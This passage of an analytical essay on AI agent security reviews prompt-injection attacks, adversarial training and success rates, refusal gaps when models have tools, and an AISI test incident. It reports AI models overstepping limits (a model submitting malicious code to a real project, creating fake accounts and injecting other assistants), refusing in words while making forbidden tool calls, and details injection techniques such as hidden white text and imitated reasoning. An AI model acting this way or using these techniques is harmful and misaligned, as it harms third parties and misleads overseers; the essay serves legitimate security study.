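| Command-line tools that use an LLM | Control codes in the output hijacked the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
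| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | The agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | The agent leaked secrets after reading a malicious support ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Secret keys leaked through network lookups | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer | A web page persuaded the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

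Least privilege appears six times, complete mediation three times, and the other two principles twice each. These counts involve some judgement, because the paper's text also lists complete mediation and tamper resistance for the Cursor attack, while its table leaves them out. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the earlier paper by Christodorescu and colleagues. They show what a skilled attacker can find, but not how common each kind of failure is. Almost any data theft also counts as a violation of secure information flow, so finding that violation in all eleven attacks is less impressive than it looks.

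The DeepSeek and command-line cases are better evidence that the problems are familiar. In both, the harm came from ordinary software that ran or displayed the model's output without adequate checks. Web developers had faced the same kind of attack for years before chatbots existed.

### Old weaknesses, larger losses

Tests of commercial products have found similar weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. One product was an assistant that fixed bugs reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An outsider could file a bug report containing instructions that the model could read but people viewing the page could not see. When a project's owner asked the assistant to handle the report, the assistant could follow those instructions. The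 assistant ran only approved commands, but some of those could launch other programs, which let the testers take control of the machine. Poor isolation then gave them access to copies of code from other projects.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that many vulnerabilities in agents are "not fundamentally novel". Yet they write that agents bring "fundamentally different risks", because the company's monitoring ignored malicious activity that came from the company's own trusted service. They compare the agent to an insider under outside control. Security teams have long worried about insiders, but an attacker can take control of an agent with a bug report, which wouldn't usually work on an employee.

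Pirch and colleagues tried sixteen attacks on four open-source agents. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, was vulnerable to all sixteen, and IronClaw, a version designed for security, was vulnerable to seven. All four agents let one user extract another user's secrets, a problem that operating systems address by isolating processes. In these tests, the agents ran on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers ran OpenClaw on GPT-5.5 without adapting the attacks, only five of the sixteen worked, which is still too many for a system that holds someone's private data.

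Two larger collections of failures also look mostly familiar. *aiAuthZ* (2026) re-examines eleven case studies from a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email, files and memory. It classes seven as failures of identity or authorisation, though it also proposes an authorisation system, which may have influenced the classification. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470 security advisories. It adapts five categories from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and adds a sixth for manipulation of the model's context, which according to the paper has no equivalent in traditional frameworks.

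The possible damage has clearly grown. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while wider access has increased the potential harm. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine. Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, so if failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, the expected loss would be ten times larger, even though the failures were of the same kind as before.

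### Where the old architecture fits badly

The position paper concedes that agents don't fit naturally into established security designs. A developer who writes a phone app knows what it will do and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's permissions have to be derived from the request its user types.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. The software could clear the context before working out the new permissions, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the software keeps the context, it has to set permissions while the context may contain text that a stranger wrote to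 influence them.

Agents also lack stable layers at which to enforce rules. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser can write, and the browser controls which websites receive its cookies. Each enforces rules about things it can recognise. An agent turns a sentence directly into clicks, commands and network requests, and "don't share confidential information" can't be translated into a rule about which individual clicks to block.

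An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds, because it may need to follow a tool's manual or a link to a related issue. Browsers have a comparable problem with scripts from other websites, but they can usually identify a script's source and restrict what it does. Agents often have no reliable record of an instruction's source and no reliable way to limit its effects. A second LLM could interpret requests and act as the reference monitor, but attackers could try to fool it too, and nobody could prove that it would always enforce the intended policy.

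### Whether this concedes the opposing view

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) treats such difficulties as a breakdown of traditional security, which it says relies on predictable components and fixed permissions. This is only half right, because operating systems have never needed programs to be predictable, and the reference monitor exists because they aren't. But operating systems have generally relied on someone being able to write the policy in advance, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose agent.

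Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, gives some support to the view that this is unfinished engineering. Noyan trained a small model to read a description of an office task and choose which of 15 permissions the agent should receive. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure created by granting every permission, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%. Those totals include permissions removed by mistake, and about 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed, more than double the limit Noyan set for practical use. The test used only 100 tasks at an invented company, and an attacker who could alter the task description could still obtain excessive permissions.

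Even perfectly chosen permissions wouldn't stop an agent from leaking private information. An inbox agent that answers questions about scheduling must be able to read the calendar and write to people outside the company. Using only these two permissions, a stranger might get it to reveal, by email, that its user will be at a hospital on Thursday. To prevent this, a policy would have to define which details are private in each conversation. The position paper accepts that the meaning of words such as "sensitive" depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express.

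Chatbots also have difficulty separating instructions from data, so that difficulty doesn't show that agents bring a new kind of problem. Setting permissions for an open-ended task is a new problem for agents, since a chatbot without tools has no such permissions to set. Even so, most of the case that agents bring familiar problems still holds. Fixed rules, such as a shorter list of safe commands or a settings file that the agent can't edit, would have stopped several of the eleven attacks without solving either problem. The hospital example is harder to dismiss, because the agent would be using the right tools for the right kind of task and only the content of its reply would be wrong.

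## Whether training can make a model ignore instructions hidden in data

The problem is hard to fix because, as David C explained, an LLM receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens. Developers label the parts of a prompt as standing instructions, a user's request or a tool result, but those labels are part of the same stream, and only training makes the model treat the parts differently.

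Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, writes an agent's next action as a random draw:

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)

The probability that an agent takes action aₜ depends on the session history Hₜ₋₁, the latest observation oₜ₋₁, and the model's internal numbers θ, which are the only part that training changes. The user's goal is in the history and a stranger's email arrives as an observation, so both influence the action. Training can make a dangerous action very unlikely after the kinds of email that developers thought to include in training, but it doesn't create a rule that forbids the action after every possible email. The disagreement is mostly about how unlikely training can make the action when an attacker is searching for an email that triggers it.

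### One email, two outcomes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model before its release in September, illustrates the attack with an email whose hidden text asks for a month of internal messages. In the inbox example, it would go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to clear out newsletters and answer anything about scheduling. The software adds her request to the context.
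2. The model calls the search tool to find emails about meetings.
3. The software appends the results, including a stranger's email that proposes Tuesday at three. Below the signature, white letters on a white background tell the assistant to forward last month's internal messages to an outside address first, so that the organiser can confirm the room.
4. The model reads the whole context and produces its next tool call. If the attack fails, the call is a reply about Tuesday. If it succeeds, the call forwards the messages.
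5. The software carries out the call, because the agent has permission to send mail, and the loop continues. The agent's final note may mention only that it answered three people about meetings.

A summariser running on the same model would read the same white text, but at worst its summary would contain a false or puzzling sentence.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 versions of each attack. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, which is roughly what can happen to a summariser, and others aimed to change something in the application the agent was using. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 40.57% of the attacks on the answer succeeded, compared with 7.90% of the attacks on the application. The figures were 81.43% and 28.52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 96.86% and 83.51% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two kinds of attack were tested on different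 tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, these models seem to resist harmful actions better than false answers, which partly offsets the greater damage an agent can do.

"Ignore instructions in data" is also too simple as a training goal. An email that asks "could we make it half past three?" contains an instruction from a stranger, and the user wants the agent to act on it. The model has to work out which requests serve the user's goal. Even a model that ignored every instruction in data would not stop the invoice theft described earlier, because that email only stated a false address.

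### How developers train models to resist

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, traces the indirect form to *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper in which Greshake and colleagues compromised real applications built on LLMs. AgentDojo, a widely used test from 2024, gave models simple tools and put a prewritten attack into a tool's result. By autumn 2025 such fixed attacks rarely worked on the leading models, so AgentDojo's early results are a poor guide to current systems.

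One reason for the improvement is the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses it. The prompt marks each piece of text with a privilege level, such as system, developer, user or tool response, and training teaches the model to obey the higher level when instructions conflict. The stranger's email arrives in a tool response, so it ranks below the user's request. This works best when the conflict is obvious. The white text in the example doesn't contradict the user's request, because it presents the forwarding as a step towards arranging her meeting.

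Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Wallace and colleagues argue that attacks collected from people are too few, because a model can learn those patterns and stay vulnerable to others. They therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. In each round, the software picks a task and a place for the attack, usually a tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal such as sending a secret key to a website. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits its best one. Once the attack has been checked to ensure it changes only what a real attacker could change, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise earn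 the reward by ignoring everything it read, which would make it useless.

In one attack, GPT-Red wrote a fake search result that imitated the defending model's reasoning and included an invented policy. Although the text had the lowest privilege level, the defending model treated it as its own earlier reasoning and sent out the simulated user data.

OpenAI has used earlier versions of this attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model so far, but write that robustness "remains far from solved". Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini on adaptive attacks cut their success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks, but that "no model is completely immune". Google's stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive.

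Developers also add detectors, which are separate classifiers that look for injections. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, a second classifier checks the tool calls going out, so an attack has to get past both. Detectors can lower the risk a good deal, but David C warns against any that rely on blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. (Controls that limit what an agent may do, whatever its model produces, are a separate kind of defence.)

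### Success rates in 2026

An attack's success rate means little without the number of tries, the kind of attacker and the safeguards in use. "Safeguards" here means defences against injection that sit outside the model. The Claude results below come from Anthropic, and the Gemini results come from Kurakin and colleagues.

| Model and setting | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Safeguards | Scenarios broken |
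| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browser | Fixed attacks first written against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | On | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer through its screen | AI attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | Off | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | AI attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | Off | 27 of 40 |
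| Claude Opus 5, coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 200 | Off | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 200 | On | 40 of 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated tools | 16 cooperating agents running on Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | Off | 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, AgentDojo tasks | Cooperating agents running on GLM-5.3 | 25 | On | 6 of 80 |

People who expect training to teach models to ignore hidden instructions can point to a steep improvement. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. By September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 200 tries in only two of 14 such scenarios. After the release of Opus 5 in July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The Decoder's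 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on attacks failing in all 129 browser scenarios tested in Anthropic's own software.

Kurakin and colleagues provide better evidence, because they ran the same attacker against successive models. Within 320 tries, the attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 94% against 3.7 Flash, 90% against 3.8 Flash and 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models differ from older ones in more than their security training, but something in Argon clearly helps. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted only 1% of the attacks, despite scoring well on general ability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which analyses a large public competition, also found that a model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its general ability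 did. If robustness depends on how developers train a model, more and better training may well improve it further.

No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode in 110 browser scenarios with ten tries at each, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If those 1,100 tries were independent, a true rate of nearly 0.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The attacks were also fixed, and their writers had developed them against an older model.

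Results also depend on which attacks are used and how success is judged. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries for Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5 on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, though its rules for routing some requests to older models may also have affected the figure. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many model families, counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised when an LLM judged them and 15.4% when a fixed rule did.

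### Attackers that adapt

A fixed attack is written before the attacker encounters the defence, but real attackers can look at what failed and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used LLMs to repeatedly rewrite attacks against twelve published defences. According to a summary by Kurakin and colleagues, success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

Adapting attacks has also made them far more successful against newer models. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5, and adapted versions succeeded on 65.23%. *IterInject* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 248 cases each. Its opening attacks succeeded in only 19 of the 992 cases, but revising them after each failure raised the total to 635. The totals for individual models varied widely, from 86 for GLM-5.1 to 237 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

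People also adapt their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 competitors made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They broke every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competitors could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, but they also had to make the agent conceal what it had done. By autumn 2026, attacks from this competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues set out to check whether this meant the problem was nearly solved.

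The attacker is a swarm of eight teams of two agents. Each agent can test 20 versions of an attack, read a ranking of the best versions so far, and share notes with the others. Each of the 100 scenarios gives the target model tools from two unrelated fields. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attack has to make the model record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The goals are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to leak a password because the harm is obvious, yet follow a stranger's instruction in a less alarming case. Harmless goals test whether the model follows the hierarchy at all, and an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful whole. These rates may therefore overstate how often a model would do something plainly malicious. They are more relevant to requests that look like ordinary office work, such as forwarding invoices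 to a new address.

The attacker's strength made a large difference. Swarms running on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, while a swarm running on Argon itself broke 13. The Argon swarm was better at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task needed, and at wording its instructions so they didn't look suspicious. Testing only with the weaker attackers would have overstated Argon's resistance.

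Anthropic's coding tests also show that the success rate of attacks depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an AI attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. Against Opus 5 with the probes off, 2.68% of tries succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and 90.93% succeeded. The probes cut that to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. VentureBeat had reported in February that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 tries in a constrained coding setting with no safeguards, which had made coding look safe.

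Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a realistic threat. Both versions of the attacker trained on the scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and is more likely to be caught with repeated attempts. This is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast. It doesn't make 2.68% a better forecast, because Gray Swan produced that figure with a weaker attacker under the same favorable conditions.

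Fable 5.1's own results in these tests are hard to interpret because a classifier that guards against misuse in cybersecurity sends some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When probes were not in use, 56.87% of the stronger attacker's attempts succeeded, all through responses by Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. The result also shows a problem with layered defences, since a safeguard against one danger sent requests to a model that was more exposed to another. Opus 5's results include some responses from Opus 4.8 as well, although the stronger attacker also defeated Opus 5 directly.

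### What many tries add up to

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per try, Fable 5.1's rate for a single fixed attack on the Gray Swan benchmark, 1,000 tries also give about 63%. Anthropic notes that an attacker with no particular victim in mind can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. A success rate that seems negligible to one user can therefore be high enough for such an attacker.

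Real attempts aren't independent, so the simple formula overestimates how often repeated attacks on one target succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates for that late-2025 model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Opus 5 shows the same pattern with the weaker version of Shade. At 2.68% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have broken nearly all 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 27. Some scenarios are much harder than others, so most of the successes come from the easy ones.

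Dependence can also help the attacker, because an email that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on other copies that do similar tasks. An attacker can pay for an account, practise on his own inbox until an email works, and send his victims only that version. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as a sign that someone is refining an attack, but this only catches people who practise on the company's own system. Practising on one model can also help an attacker against another. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

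### Whether the gap can close

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Training, detection and marking external text as data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that some risk will always remain, and that an LLM may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate it. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

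The argument is a sound reason to expect no guarantee, but it is much weaker evidence about how often attacks will succeed. A model with no built-in boundary could still resist so reliably that attackers went back to other methods, such as stealing passwords. The improvement from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon shows that success rates can fall a long way without such a boundary. But the same research gives a reason to doubt that they will stay low. Argon itself was the most effective attacker against Argon, so each advance in general ability may produce a better attacker as well as a better defender. Wallace and colleagues hope to use every improved model to train a stronger attacker, which then helps to train the next model. A developer can do this before release, but the released model stays the same while attackers keep improving.

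A useful test would freeze a model together with its safeguards and publish how they work. Attackers would get tools at least as capable as the model, and scenarios that neither side had trained on. Their goals would include ordinary-looking requests as well as obvious thefts, and the testers would also measure how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed. The most informative result would be how the share of scenarios broken changes with the number of tries. For Gemini 4 Argon, that share was still rising steeply when the budget ran out, from 13% at 150 tries to 34% at 320. If the share levelled off close to zero, and stayed there when the testers repeated the attack a year later with newer models, training would have solved the problem for most practical purposes. If it kept rising with more tries or better attackers, David C would be right in practice as well as in principle.

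How low the attack success rate must be depends on what the agent is allowed to do. One success in 10,000 attempts might be tolerable for an agent that can only archive newsletters, since its user can recover them. For an agent that pays invoices, whether that rate is tolerable would depend on how many strangers can write to it and how much it can pay out before somebody notices.

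## Whether a model behaves as well with tools as in conversation

Developers have long tested a model's safety by sending it harmful requests in conversation and counting its refusals. Those counts matter for agents too, because even when no stranger has hidden instructions for an agent to follow, a user can ask it for something harmful, or it can overstep on a legitimate task. If a model refuses less often once it has tools, a good result in conversation overstates the safety of an agent built on it.

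*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes an early case in which a web-browsing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. People had reworded the agent's prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the browser.

### Adding tools one step at a time

Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as both a chatbot and an agent. They used identically worded harmful requests from ToolSafety, a collection of tool-use scenarios. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They report this comparison only for Llama.

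Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), using eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and varied the instructions around each request while leaving the request itself unchanged. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

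| Model | Conversation | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
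| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the instructions asked for an answer in ordinary English. They fell further when the instructions told the model to act.

Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of requests in conversation in one study and 94% in the other. The studies used different requests and scoring, so the size of the gap between conversation and tool use depends on the test as well as the model. Rodríguez and colleagues also scored the two settings differently, using an LLM to judge conversational replies but searching the agent's output for particular tool calls. They acknowledge that such differences may explain part of the gap.

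*Behavior Beyond Text* tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Twenty fixed rules defined an unsafe call, such as one that requested protected health data or left a required approval field empty. Under ordinary wording, the models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. The pressure wording raised Qwen's figure to 66%, the highest in the study, but changed the other four models' figures by six percentage points or less. Larger models were not clearly safer, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused, a higher share than two much smaller models did.

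Command R's low figure is less reassuring because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Also, only the prompts in the versions with tools named specific tools to use, so the study measures the combined effect of having tools and being asked to use them.

### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse and act in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool that fetched a web page. They paired 296 harmful requests with real pages on the same subjects. The models called the tool at least 95% of the time when asked to summarise the page, and between 8% and 90% of the time, depending on the model, when the request was harmful. They also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the cases where they called the tool on a harmful request.

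The tool could only read, so those calls did no damage themselves, and a careful assistant might open a page before deciding whether to help. But on average across the seven models, 74.5% of the responses that followed a call were harmful.

Models also gave harmful answers without calling the tool. Mistral-7B called it on only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so a test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it safest. But it answered many of the other requests from its own knowledge, and 67% of its responses overall were harmful, the third-highest rate.

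Cartagena and Teixeira looked for the same mismatch in six of the leading models of February 2026. They gave the models simulated tools in six fields, and most of their requests used jailbreaks. In their example, when asked for clinical data, a model replied, "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols", but called the forbidden database tool anyway. Even when the standing instructions told models to check that each action was authorised, models refused in words but made a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 79% of the runs where it refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7%.

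Those figures come from scoring the model's final message, written after its tool calls had finished. A model might look up patient records, see that they are private and decline to pass them on. It would be right to refuse at that point, but the look-up would still be a breach. The study also had no separate run without tools, so it can't show whether the models would have refused the same requests in chat.

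Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of that lead came from runs in which it made no tool calls at all, which were 74% of its total. In runs with at least one call, every model avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided to follow good security practice, but then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls blocked it. Across all six models, such controls reduced leaks of personal data but had no measurable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

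### Why a refusal fails to carry over

One explanation is that the model still registers a request as harmful, but this has less influence on a tool call than on a written answer. To test it, researchers look at activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. They record the activations for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called the refusal direction, is roughly the pattern that tends to go with refusing. A new request gets a score for how strongly its activations match that pattern:

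s = h · r / ‖r‖

Here h is the request's activations, r is the refusal direction and ‖r‖ is its length.

Pan and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1-8B, a harmful request outscored a harmless one in 93% of possible pairs in chat, but in only 74% in the full agent format. Neither a description of the agent's role nor a large amount of harmless padding of the same length lowered the figure. Most of the drop came from the tool specifications, which are normally written in JSON, a structured data format. The figure recovered to 89% when the same specifications were written as plain text, but was only 78% when the format stayed and nonsense words replaced the content. They suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat the format as a cue to act.

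One experiment tested this by subtracting the change that the format causes in the model's activations as it ran. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5%. Doubling the adjustment made 78% of the outputs unusable, so the experiment provides evidence about the cause but not a practical safeguard.

Rodríguez and colleagues attribute more of the problem to what happens after a model detects harm. A direction learned in conversation still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present, with the harmful request scoring higher in 76% to 91% of pairs. But with tools, requests needed a higher score before models became more likely than not to refuse them. Most models refused even low-scoring requests in conversation, whereas with tools they tended to refuse only high-scoring ones.

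A single direction can't fully explain the gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* describes an experiment that restored the refusal score to its chat level while the model had tools. This reversed 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma 3 27B but only 13% to 34% in the other four models, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Removing the direction in chat made refusals more common in Qwen and Gemma, when it should have made them rarer. No one has established which stage of training creates the gap.

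### Whether refusal training carries over

If written refusals and tool calls were entirely separate, training a model to refuse in writing would not affect its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

The training carried over well in three models. Calls on harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still made at least 95% of the calls needed for harmless requests. The training did more damage to the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its calls on harmless requests fell to 81%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call markers. Nawal and colleagues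 trained each model only once, with one recipe, so a better recipe might have avoided some of this damage.

Pan and colleagues tried a fix called SafeKeep that needs no training. It first shows the model the request and the tool specifications in plain text and asks whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. Only requests that pass go on to the normal agent. Across Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and two small open-weight models, refusals of harmful requests rose from an average of 24% to 71%. But for Llama 3.1-8B, the published accuracy figures imply that the share of harmless requests handled correctly fell from about 99% to 86%.

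The plain-text format mattered less for GPT-5.4-mini, so its effect may be weaker in some commercial models. With the same safety check but the specifications in their usual format, GPT-5.4-mini refused 66% of harmful requests, compared with 57% under SafeKeep, though it also got more requests wrong overall.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small, because researchers can inspect their activations and normally can't inspect those of commercial models. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning where they could, although leading agents often rely on it. Nawal and colleagues tested three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which called the web tool on 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones. The models clearly distinguished between the two, but the study had no matching conversations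 without the tool for comparison. None of these studies compares the strongest models of late 2026 on the same requests with and without tools.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The best evidence about frontier models comes from a test of their hacking ability that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In each run, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

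Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted the code, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against misuse for hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. AISI (2026) later concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm.

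During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated how far this explained the attack. They took the compacted summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. With each version of the summary, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

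After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays. In those three, it attacked even though the instruction was in the summary, whereas Summer Yue thought her agent had deleted her email because compaction lost her instruction.

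Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models.

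Unlike in the refusal experiments, nobody had asked for anything harmful, and the model had the same long history in its context whether it was answering or acting. Tools alone therefore can't explain the mismatch. A direct question makes a model consider harm, but a difficult task may not. Models mentioned harm to real people in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

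Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting weak arguments because they allowed it to finish the task. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

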